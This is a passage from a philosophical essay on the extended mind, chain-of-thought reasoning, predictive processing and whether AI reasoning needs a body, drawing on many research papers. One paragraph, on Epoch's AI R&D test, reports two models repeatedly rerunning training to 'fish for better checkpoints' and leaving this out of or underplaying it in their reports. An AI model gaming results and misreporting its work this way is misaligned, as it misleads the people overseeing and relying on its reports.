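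Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges Irish customers the wrong tax. The model requests a search of the shop's code for "tax". A surrounding program, called a harness, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then requests a test, reads the result, and writes in a file that the Irish rate is out of date. Later, when the early part of the work no longer fits in its input, the model opens the file and uses the note to correct the rate.

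This agent meets both requirements. The harness still does the searching, but it does so when the model issues a query, as George might search for Otto when asked, and the results affect the model's next query. The agent's file also avoids one weakness of Otto's notebook, since the model can find and correct an old entry if something prompts it to look. So if Digital Andy failed only because it didn't start its own searches, many agents of 2025 and 2026 should count as extended computing systems. Smart and colleagues expect that their objection won't apply to such systems, but they leave open whether theories of the extended mind should cover machines at all.

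Engineers have proposed their own tests. *The Library Theorem* (2026) considers a model with an indexed set of files, and counts the two as one extended system only if the model consults the files instead of relying on what it learned in training. This is the first requirement again. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds a speed requirement. On its account, an outside store can become an agent's own working memory if reading it is fast compared with a step of reasoning and the agent's loop is built to consult it. A store inside the agent's own process takes about 100 microseconds to read and qualifies, while one across a network takes about 110 milliseconds and remains an external tool.

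The speed test is hard to apply to Otto, who may need several seconds to find a page. The idea of a built-in loop conflicts more seriously with Smart's second requirement, because a program that consults the store at every step resembles the Digital Andy app. But such a program also resembles Otto, who opens his notebook out of habit. None of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for the notebook requires him to decide each time to consult it.

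*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that many recent improvements in agents came from surrounding the model with lasting memory, reusable instructions and standard ways to call tools. This is close to Clark's account of how people came to reason better than their brains alone would allow. In *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, Smart (2017) proposed that people could also be parts of an extended system centred on a machine. An agent that asks its user for a missing fact might be an example. But Smart did not count all human help as part of such a system. Amazon's recommendations rely on what other customers bought, and he thought those customers only make the machine's problem easier.

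None of this gives an agent an extended belief about Irish tax. The agent would need other beliefs and desires for the file to fit in with, and being able to open the file doesn't show that it has any.

### Written steps as extra computation

Chain-of-thought reasoning, which needs no database, is the closest parallel to pencil and paper. A language model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model might write 48 for 12 × 4, then 360 for 12 × 30, then their sum, 408.

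Writing tokens adds computing power because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it has 50, information can go through at most 50 sequential stages before the next token appears, however hard the question is. Attention gives each position access to earlier ones, but only to what their lower layers have calculated, so it doesn't lengthen the chain. Writing a token lengthens it because the token enters again at the bottom layer. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to 50,000 sequential stages.

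Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* with a task like tracking five cups as someone shuffles them. If the cups start as ABCDE and the first two change places, the order is BACDE. If the last cup then moves to the front, it is EBACD. Each order is easy to work out from the one before, but nobody knows a method that finds the final order in a fixed number of stages however many shuffles there are. Small transformers that had to answer immediately were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among five possibilities. Those that wrote down the order after each shuffle solved the task.

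Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained other transformers to predict the same intermediate orders without being able to read them back. These models still did little better than chance for most lengths, which means the benefit came from using the written steps as input, as a person does with the digits in long multiplication.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power different amounts of writing add. In the table, n is the length of the input, and the middle column ignores constant factors:

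| Steps allowed | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what a fixed number of parallel stages can do |
| log n | About 10 | Slightly more at most |
| n | 1,000 | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Also find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n |

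Some of these limits depend on conjectures that most computer scientists accept. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. In effect, the transformer takes the place of Turing's person with pencil and paper. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Multiplication illustrates the difference. In principle it doesn't require a long chain of steps, but Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found that a small transformer given ordinary training on questions and answers got less than 1 per cent of products of two four-digit numbers right. A larger one did no better. They then trained a two-layer transformer on examples with written steps, removing a few more steps each round until only the question and answer remained, and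 this model got every product right without writing out any steps.

Bai and colleagues looked inside this network and found that its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the input. Its second layer then collected the results needed for each digit of the answer. The network had internalized the tool, as people do when they calculate by picturing an abacus. The ordinary network learned the first and last digits of the answer but never the middle ones, which depend on the most pairs.

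*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes neural networks' difficulty with multiplication to the layout of the digits. When the digits are in a single line, the ones that have to be combined are far apart. In a two-dimensional grid, as on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits, and a network with 321 adjustable parameters can do the multiplication. This supports Clark's view that the arrangement of symbols on a page contributes to reasoning, though here a designer chose the arrangement.

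A chain of thought is less clearly outside the model than paper is outside a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats everything in the model's current input as working memory and compares only the agent's stored files to a notebook. By that standard, a chain of thought is more like talking to oneself. A language model has no skull to mark the boundary between inside and outside, but the argument about computing power depends only on a network writing symbols and reading them back.

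### Do the steps produce the answer?

A student may guess a result and then write out a proof, and a model could do something similar. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that when a model answers better after writing out steps, we can't tell from that alone whether the text, the extra computation or the model's hidden activity made the difference. Some recent models do better at mathematics when meaningless filler precedes the answer, so for these models, extra computation alone must explain part of the gain.

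In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and collected 45,000 answers. Einstein and the other expected items normally appeared in more than 99 per cent of answers. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding the expected item into the reasoning, that item appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent, depending on the model and the wording. The reasoning text can clearly affect the answer. But the inserted sentence was practically an instruction, and following an instruction is different from working out a result.

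Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied models' own reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the end, and its answer hardly changed after that. Gemma 4 reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

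They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics, changing each affected number by up to five:

| Numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the jump | Same answer after changes following it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a model with altered later steps could still read the intact earlier ones, while a model with altered earlier steps had no other steps to read. Even so, the early steps clearly mattered. In many cases, the model was also confident of a different answer for a while before it reached its final one. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effect. But many of those steps recheck the answer, and a check that finds no mistake should leave the answer unchanged.

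Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could solve without writing, where the text may contribute nothing. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), a small model had to combine a celebrity's country of birth with that country's capital. The answer, Canberra, was readable in the model's internal activity at the question mark, before it had written "Australia". The model resembles Inga with a notebook she doesn't need. But Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models seldom plan far ahead in this way, and that written steps remain crucial for multi-step tasks.

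*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a finer test, in which the experimenters generated 50 continuations from each step to see which steps changed the likely answer. These steps were much more common with the model's long "thinking" mode off, so a longer text can contain a smaller share of steps that matter. Useful steps also do not have to form a valid argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) observes that developers often reward a model for reaching the right answer without considering whether the steps lead to it.

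Long multiplication on paper is stricter, since a wrong digit in the first row normally makes the product wrong. A model comes closer to this when it writes a program and has a computer run it. If it writes 47 × 63 instead of 47 × 36 by mistake, the computer returns 2,961 instead of 1,692. The answer then depends on the written symbols, although the computer does the multiplication.

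## The brain as a prediction engine, and what Clark says language models lack

A language model writes its intermediate steps by predicting one token after another. Clark thinks that brains are prediction engines too, though of a different kind. He took up the idea after *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), according to the Dropbox interview *The Mind at Work* (2021). In *Surfing Uncertainty*, a blog post with the same title as his 2016 book, Clark recalls that for many years he thought the brain was probably "a rag-bag of different tricks", but that he had come to hope a few core principles might lie behind much of what it does.

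Clark changed his mind because of predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input, and act and learn to reduce the errors in those predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed its most ambitious version, active inference.

### Predictions down, errors up

In predictive processing, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level sends back the error, the difference between its actual activity and the prediction, and the higher level revises its prediction until little error remains. Vision scientists used to describe seeing as a mostly one-way process, in which early stages of the visual system detect spots and edges and later stages assemble them into surfaces and objects.

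In *Embodied Prediction* (2015), Clark compares this to a parlour game. One player describes a room that only the other can see, and says there is a vase of yellow flowers on the table. The other player speaks only to correct a mistake. If she says the flowers aren't yellow, he tries red, and her silence means he is right. Clark uses the game to qualify a claim that supporters of the theory sometimes make, that errors replace sensory information in the brain. The error is the signal minus the prediction, so adding the prediction back recovers the signal.

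In an early demonstration in 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a layered network to predict small patches of natural scenes. Some of its units came to behave like certain cells in the visual cortex, which respond strongly to a short line but less as the line gets longer. This is an odd response for a line detector. The network's units responded this way because most lines in natural scenes are long, so the higher level predicted a long line and a short one produced an error.

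### How much an error counts

The brain should not trust every error equally. The theory therefore weights each error by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, a measure of how widely a signal scatters around the true value. Suppose that a man walking home expects his gate to be 10 metres ahead, with a variance of 4, and his eyes put it at 14 metres. The best way to combine the two is the rule from Grush's emulator, on which the new estimate is the prediction plus K times the error. The variances determine K:

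K = variance of the prediction ÷ (variance of the prediction + variance of the signal)

| Conditions | Variance of the signal | K | New estimate | Variance of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 | 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 m | 0.8 |
| Fog | 16 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 | 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 m | 3.2 |

The man mostly believes his eyes in daylight but mostly sees what he expected in fog. The brain has to estimate these variances too, and a bad estimate can be dangerous. Clark mentions a police officer who expects a gun and briefly seems to see one in the hand of someone holding a phone. More evidence should soon correct the mistake, but perhaps too late.

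### Moving to make a prediction come true

The man at the gate reduces error by changing his estimate, but he could also change the signal. In the interview, Clark gives the example of sipping coffee. The brain predicts the sensations of lifting the cup to the lips. This prediction is false while the cup is on the table, so the arm moves until the prediction is true. The brain has to give little weight to the signals from the resting arm, or it would correct the prediction instead and the arm wouldn't move.

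Clark and Grush's emulator received a copy of a separate motor command. In *Embodied Prediction*, Clark drops the separate command, because the prediction of how the movement will feel drives the muscles. Goals become predictions as well. The brain predicts the outcome it needs instead of calculating the penalties and rewards of a movement and then choosing.

### Plans, tools and feelings

Choosing a job requires predictions about actions a person may never take. Clark (2024), in *Extending the predictive mind*, calls these counterfactual predictions, and argues that the brain selects actions by comparing the prediction errors it would expect from each. On this account, the man with the offer in Oslo uses his prediction machinery offline to work out what a winter there would be like.

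*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* explains that the mathematics gives credit both for reaching goals and for reducing uncertainty. In simplified form,

value of a plan = expected match with the person's goals + expected gain in information

Suppose Otto knows only that the museum is on one of four streets, all equally likely. If he sets off at once, he has a one in four chance of choosing the right street. Opening his notebook brings him no closer to the museum, but a reliable entry removes all his uncertainty, a gain of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A plan that starts with the notebook therefore scores higher, unless the notebook is hard to reach. Clark thinks this solves the old puzzle, raised by the extended mind, of how a brain comes to use the right outside resource at the right time. It explains well why people use tools, but it doesn't answer Rupert, because a mind confined to the head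 could choose its tools in the same way.

*Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), which Clark co-wrote, extends the theory to feelings by proposing that people feel good when they reduce error faster than they expected and bad when they reduce it more slowly. For example, Sudoku fans look for puzzles of just the right difficulty, and a driver in an unexpected traffic jam gets frustrated because the prediction of arriving soon keeps failing. These feelings affect choice, since progress makes people more confident in what they are doing and frustration makes them try something else. Unlike Damasio's somatic marker, which records how an option turned out before, these feelings track how well things are going now.

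### What happens to the rag-bag

In this account, perception, movement, feeling and deliberation all come from one process, rather than the several described in the 2003 chapter. The account still includes the simple shortcuts. In *Radical predictive processing* (2015), Clark argues that a predictive brain can combine them with strategies that need a lot of knowledge, and switch between the two to suit the task.

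It is less clear how much unity this gives him. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), a later post in the same series, Clark suggests that the unity may exist only at a "meta-level". The brain would use its estimates of uncertainty to choose between strategies, some of which need not involve prediction. If so, the brain still has a rag-bag of strategies, and the theory explains how it chooses between them.

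Clark also brings back internal models, a change of emphasis for someone who had admired robots that did without them. He thinks the models exist to select actions, and rejects the idea of an inner replica so rich that the organism could ignore the world. He also thinks people arrange their surroundings so that simple predictions are enough. For example, a driver on a cliff-top road only has to correct errors relative to the white lines.

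*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers kept a worm from moving and recorded 109 of its neurons, the activity still followed loops that corresponded to crawling forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and his colleagues treat this as a minimal model, mainly of the worm's own movements.

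### The argument about passive AI

Clark compared brains with text predictors before ChatGPT existed. In the 2015 post, he pointed out that grammar helps a system predict the next word, and that trying to predict the next word is a good way to learn grammar. Clark (2024) returns to the comparison in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, an essay for *Time*. Brains and generative AI both learn a generative model, which captures the regularities in some kind of data well enough to produce new examples. ChatGPT learns its model from text, while a brain learns from sensory signals.

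Clark argues that text gives models like ChatGPT "a real window onto our world", because writers have described how almost everything looks, tastes and sounds. But he thinks these models lack action. Seeing his cat goes with seeing his furniture, though neither causes the other, while treading on the cat's tail causes wailing. A creature that has to act needs to tell correlation from causation, and brains learn to do this partly by predicting how their own actions will change what they sense next.

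Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, a paper whose authors include Clark and Friston, call generative AI of this kind passive, and state the conclusion more firmly. Together, the two publications support an argument like this:

1. A system genuinely understands talk about the world only if its model is anchored to the world.
2. Only a system that acts, senses the results and corrects its predictions can anchor its model.
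3. Living things do this, because they have to control what their actions do to their bodies and surroundings.
4. A language model learns from text. It gets a "verbal fossil trail" of other people's actions, but it can't act to test its own model.
5. So a language model doesn't genuinely understand talk about the world.

The argument depends mostly on the word "only" in the second premise. Clark calls it plausible that biological minds anchor their knowledge only by intervening, which is weaker than saying that nothing else could anchor it. He also compares a language model to someone who has a library of every past experiment but can't run a new one. That person couldn't settle a question nobody had tested, but they would know a great deal about causes, and it seems wrong to say that they understood none of it. Astronomers, for instance, understand stars without being able to intervene on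 them. Clark could answer that astronomers handled ordinary objects as children, and that their later understanding rests on this. That answer is reasonable, but it needs evidence that such understanding couldn't rest on anything else.

Clark also argued that some of the brain's predictions help keep a person alive. People feel thirst before they are in danger, for example, so they can drink in time. Such predictions matter to the person in a way that no prediction matters to ChatGPT. People also know that they have beliefs, and they use science and argument to test them. Clark saw a very large gap between this and current AI, but he thought that none of the missing features was obviously out of reach.

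### What Clark has said since

In the 2021 interview, Clark expected real progress in AI to come from systems that learned by interacting with their environments over long periods. Language models then advanced quickly without much learning of that kind, and his later statements are more cautious. In October 2024, Di Paolo and colleagues still described language models as learning passively, and thought that current models did not seem to have true understanding. But they took no position on whether these models are cognitive systems, and accepted that new designs or combining the models with robots might soon change the answer.

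They also argued that even if language models did understand, this would not refute embodied accounts of the human mind, because the text those models learn from records the experience of people with bodies. This defends the theory of human minds, but it requires admitting that a system might acquire understanding second-hand. By May 2025, in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark had turned to how people and AI systems think together.

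### Could an experiment count against it?

In a comment thread under Clark's 2015 post, the roboticist Inman Harvey posed a hard challenge to predictive processing. He asked for a test that would show whether a mechanism is predicting anything, and that would work on the wiring diagrams of a drinks machine, a thermostat, a worm's nervous system and a sunflower with every label removed. Clark replied that "error" names a role in a larger system. Engineers at a nuclear power station label some signals as departures from a predicted state, and nobody supposes that the circuit understands them. To find out whether a brain contains such signals, researchers need the whole theory plus a specific proposal about which cells do what.

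This deals with the suspicion that the theory relies on a homunculus. Harvey's request for a test is still fair, because Baltieri and colleagues easily described Watt's governor as an agent that reduces its errors. The evidence has to come from proposals about particular circuits. In 2015 Clark described that evidence as substantial but "importantly incomplete". He also noted that Michael Spratling had built a version with a different flow of predictions and errors, so neither finding one particular arrangement in the brain nor failing to find it would settle the general theory.

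Friston's version is even harder to test. In a comment on *AI and Agency*, Brains' interview with Friston, Wolfgang Stegemann complains that Friston treats his basic principle as a mathematical truth that no experiment could refute, so that only particular models built on it can be tested. Scientists often use untestable mathematics in testable models, so this is not a flaw in itself. But it means that a successful model of early vision is evidence about early vision, and the unified account Clark hopes for would need separate successful models of movement, feeling and planning.

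*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a practical obstacle to testing whether active inference is necessary for a change in what someone consciously sees. The clean experiment would be to remove active inference and see whether perception still changed. However, the term covers so much brain activity that removing all of it might leave the volunteer unconscious, so researchers have to compare more active inference with less.

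Clark raises the worry that a brain built to reduce prediction error should make people seek out a quiet dark corner, where nothing surprising happens. The usual answer is that people expect food, company and some novelty, so a dark corner soon produces errors. Di Paolo and colleagues add that people enjoy resolving errors and so seek them out. Both answers are sensible, but if a theorist can explain any behaviour by adding an expectation of it, the theory rules out very little until someone measures the expectations independently.

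### Models that enactivists don't want

Enactivists hold that minds consist in an organism's activity in its surroundings, and many of them reject inner models. They complain that predictive processing puts a veil between people and the world, because people would have direct contact only with their own predictions. Clark replies that the models guide action, and action keeps people in touch with the world. His older argument about absent things also helps him, since a prediction about a winter in Oslo that never happens stands in for something absent.

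Some philosophers think that the two sides can be reconciled. *A tale of two densities* argues that the literature has confused active inference with theories centred on the brain, and so misrepresented the role of models in it, and that active inference is itself enactive. *The Problem of Meaning* applies active inference to machines. The information in a computer ordinarily means something only to its users. If an artificial agent had to minimise its own expected errors, that need could give it its own standard for whether things were going well or badly for it. But the paper considers the objection that such an agent might merely simulate having a standard, and that a real standard might require a material body.

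### Systems that learn from what they do

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models were never entirely passive. People carry out a model's plans, other software runs on its output, and some of its text ends up on web pages that developers use to train later models. But they thought that in 2023 feedback about these effects reached models slowly or not at all, because developers trained a new model only about once a year. They agree with Clark about why feedback matters. Someone who could see only the pictures from dozens of security cameras might look for her own hair colour, but she would find herself much faster by waving and looking for the movement.

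Developers have since made the feedback much faster. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model edits a program, a computer runs the tests, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The fourth premise is false for a model trained this way, at least within software. By Clark's account, an AI that learned from the results of its own actions would start to get closer to a human grip on the world.

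Defenders of the argument have several replies. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) observes that transformers have no separate controller that sends the system's upcoming action to the part that makes predictions, although developers can treat each token as a "pseudo-action". Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for success without training it to predict the effects of its actions, and that prediction is central to Clark's account. Some robots that learn a world model do make such predictions, so they come closer to what he describes.

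Other replies concern the order of learning. Pezzulo and colleagues call training passive when someone else selects the data, and they accept that a shorter interactive stage may follow. They argue that people learn in the opposite order, starting with interaction. A child has dropped and broken things before learning the word "fragile", whereas a robot built on a language model learns the word first. But they admit that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations of some subjects, such as space, and that nobody yet knows whether passive training has a fundamental limit. If the representations do turn out alike, it is hard to see why the order should matter to understanding.

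*The Missing Reward* (2025) objects instead that even a system that learns from its own experience pursues a reward that engineers designed, and can't form or revise its own objectives. This may be a good reason to deny that the system is autonomous, but it is a weaker reason to deny that it understands. A plumber who fixes whatever the landlord asks still understands pipes. People and other animals don't choose their most basic goals either, such as relieving thirst. The difference is that people have bodies that fail if they get too many predictions wrong, and these systems don't.

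## What present AI shows about reasoning without a body

A language model has no body that suffers when its predictions are wrong, yet the best models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This challenges the claim that nothing can reason without a body to act with, but it doesn't contradict Clark's 2003 chapter, which counts bodily action as one of several sources of human good sense. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe how people became comfortable with something like the stronger claim. Computers could win at chess because programmers could write down its rules, while open conversation and common sense seemed to depend on skilled bodily activity that nobody could turn into rules. Language models, they write, "break this cease-fire between minds and machines".

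### Looking for stand-ins inside a model

A model might answer questions about absent things because it has inner states that stand for them, or only because it has learned which words tend to follow which. Its answers alone can't settle the matter, so researchers look inside, using probes and interventions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain the method with an example from grammar. A model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether the model has an inner state for a plural subject, a researcher can do the following:

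1. Run the model on many sentences, some with singular subjects and some with plural ones, and record its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h.
2. Fit a probe, which is a simple classifier. It calculates a score, w·h + b, and converts the score into a probability that the subject is plural, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score).
3. Check the probe's accuracy on new sentences.
4. Change the activity until the probe gives the opposite answer, disturbing as little else as possible, and let the model continue.

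Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (1, −1) and b is 0. Activity of (3, 1) gives a score of 2 and a probability of about 0.88 that the subject is plural. Changing the activity to (1, 3) lowers the score to −2 and the probability to about 0.12. If the model now writes "is" instead of "are", it was using that information to choose the verb.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, so the intervention is also needed. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't use those bones to know how old they are. The intervention also helps with Stich's question about what would count as a network misrepresenting something. If a model wrongly writes "is" after "keys", the probe reads "singular", and correcting the activity corrects the verb, then the error probably came from an inner state that was wrong about the subject.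 As Millière and Buckner point out, calling the state "wrong" still requires a theory of what it is supposed to track.

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random. The transformer never received a board or the rules, but probes could read from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Their error rate was as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activity to match a board with one disc flipped. This reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions of legal moves, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12.

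This is good evidence of an inner state that guides behaviour, but it is only half of what Clark and Toribio had in mind. Every move that determines the board is in the model's input, so the model is recoding something present. A study that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025 comes closer to showing that a model can represent something absent. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found activity for the word "rabbit" before the model had begun the next line, which it then ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the line ended with "habit" instead. They also injected a different final word across 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. The activity begins to shape the line before the word has been written, so it meets Clark's test for a strong representation, though the word is only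 one line ahead.

### Do these states really represent anything?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet key conditions of the main philosophical theories of representation. On an informational theory, a state represents what it carries information about, which is what probes measure. On a causal theory, a state represents what causes it. Lima causes states in language models through people who write about it. On a structural theory, relations among states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something like a map in 2023. A probe applied to the activity of the model Llama 2 as it processed place names could estimate latitude and longitude well enough to account for about 91 per cent of the variation between places around the world.

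Teleosemantic theories are harder to satisfy. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function from a history of selection, such as evolution or learning. The philosopher Patrick Butlin objected in 2021 that training on next-word prediction selects states because they help predict text, which does not give them the function of tracking the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that developers later train models on people's judgements of their answers, and people prefer true answers, so this training can select states because they track facts. Millière and Buckner conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because representation depends on the history of learning. The reply works well for subjects that raters can check, such as dates and distances. It is weaker for how wet sand feels underfoot,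 since a fluent description will satisfy most raters whether or not any state of the model tracks the feeling.

Another objection is that the inner maps may be patchworks. Later studies suggest that the Othello network works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that together usually give the right answer, rather than a single consistent procedure. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on New York taxi routes and found in 2024 that it gave almost perfect directions. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and when they closed 1 per cent of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. Tolman's rats were interesting because they could take a new route when the old one was blocked. A patchwork can still contain representations, since people's mental maps of cities are often inconsistent too, but it is less useful for thinking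 about how things might have been.

A model also needs more than representations to have beliefs. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used to fit them, so they had found something that merely correlated with truth in those statements. Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly distinguish having representations from having a mind. They argue that to have beliefs, desires and intentions, a model would also need stable dispositions to act on what it represents. They find some evidence of these dispositions in strategic games but call the data inconclusive.

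### Proofs about things nobody can see

Higher mathematics consists almost entirely of representation-hungry problems, since nobody can see or touch its objects. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is about waves in any number of dimensions. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they do so only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

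OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. OpenAI published the result that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. By 19 October there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result therefore combines two of Clark's mechanisms, since a network that learned by adjusting weights found the argument, and a formal system of the kind Haugeland described checked it without regard to the waves it describes.

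This ability also doesn't seem to require a machine built only for mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had solved an open problem about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, according to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down in three dimensions.

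The studies of Othello and rhyme used much smaller models, so they are only indirect evidence about how the provers work. But Clark's argument from deliberation also applies to the provers. Someone looking for a proof drops an assumption because of what would follow from it. A seven-dimensional wave can't influence that search itself, so something has to stand in for it, either in the network's activity or in the steps it writes down.

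Longer practical tasks test whether a system can keep to a plan, an ability Schlosser thought would be hard to explain without representations. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures this with time horizons. If a model has a time horizon of ten hours, it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours (the model itself may take much less time). The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. They also say these abilities are getting harder to measure.

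### Where the same models do badly

AI models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America describes two such tasks from METR's update. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

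Epoch has also tested whether models can invent. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to devise a new way to train language models, giving each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. At best, Sol's method gave 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, or 15 per cent after an adjustment for slower training. It also seemed to copy older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

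Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report barely mentioned the repeated runs, and Sol's left them out. Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, came closer but didn't fully match it. So the difficulty lay both in coming up with a good idea and in carrying it out.

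Models also differ in how they handle not knowing. In its AA-Omniscience test, the firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to guess)

If a model fails to answer 100 questions correctly, giving 60 wrong answers and admitting ignorance 40 times, its rate is 60 per cent. The firm has found that this rate varies widely among leading models. None of them has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why some guess so much more than others. Differences in training are a more likely cause.

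The other failures don't look like effects of having no body either, since one would expect such effects mainly in questions about pushing, lifting and falling. Inventing a training method is no more bodily than proving a theorem about waves, and the agents in Epoch's test could act, since they ran experiments and saw the results. The clearest difference is that Lean can reject a bad proof within minutes, while nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is worth a month's work. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so developers have found it easier to improve models at mathematics and programming than at judgement.

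A follower of Damasio could reply that judgement is the ability we should expect language models to lack, because they have no bodily feelings to rely on. A scientist may drop an idea because it feels unpromising, long before any result counts against it. This explanation may be right, but the evidence that people need bodily signals to choose well was already weak. The improvement in METR's test designs within a year also counts against it, since the models still had no bodies.

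### Whose body did the reasoning need?

The proofs show that a system can reason without a body of its own. On the most direct reading, they also show that reasoning never needed a body. On this reading, people reason with the help of hands, feelings and sketches because they have them, and a system with enough memory and computing power can do without. This fits the results in mathematics, and if reason has several mechanisms, a system may be strong in some and lack others. But language models learn from text that records the experience of people with bodies, as Di Paolo and colleagues pointed out, so the proofs don't show that bodies had no part in how the models came to reason.

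On a rival reading, models indirectly rely on human embodiment. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, calls language models "linguistic enactors" that take part in human practices through dialogue, without senses or movement, and draw on the experiences and purposes people have expressed in text. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly call the training text a "textual embodiment". Even mathematics may draw on bodily experience. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in 2000 that people understand sets through their experience with containers, and continuity through that of moving along a path.

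On this reading, models should have gaps where people seldom write down what their bodies can do. Qihui Xu and colleagues found such gaps in 2025 when they compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by models from OpenAI and Google. The models agreed well with people on how pleasant a thing is, less well on how it looks or smells, and least well on which parts of the body people use with it. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual qualities. These were older models, and misjudging how people use their feet is little evidence of poor reasoning. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if text conveys everything that bodies contribute.

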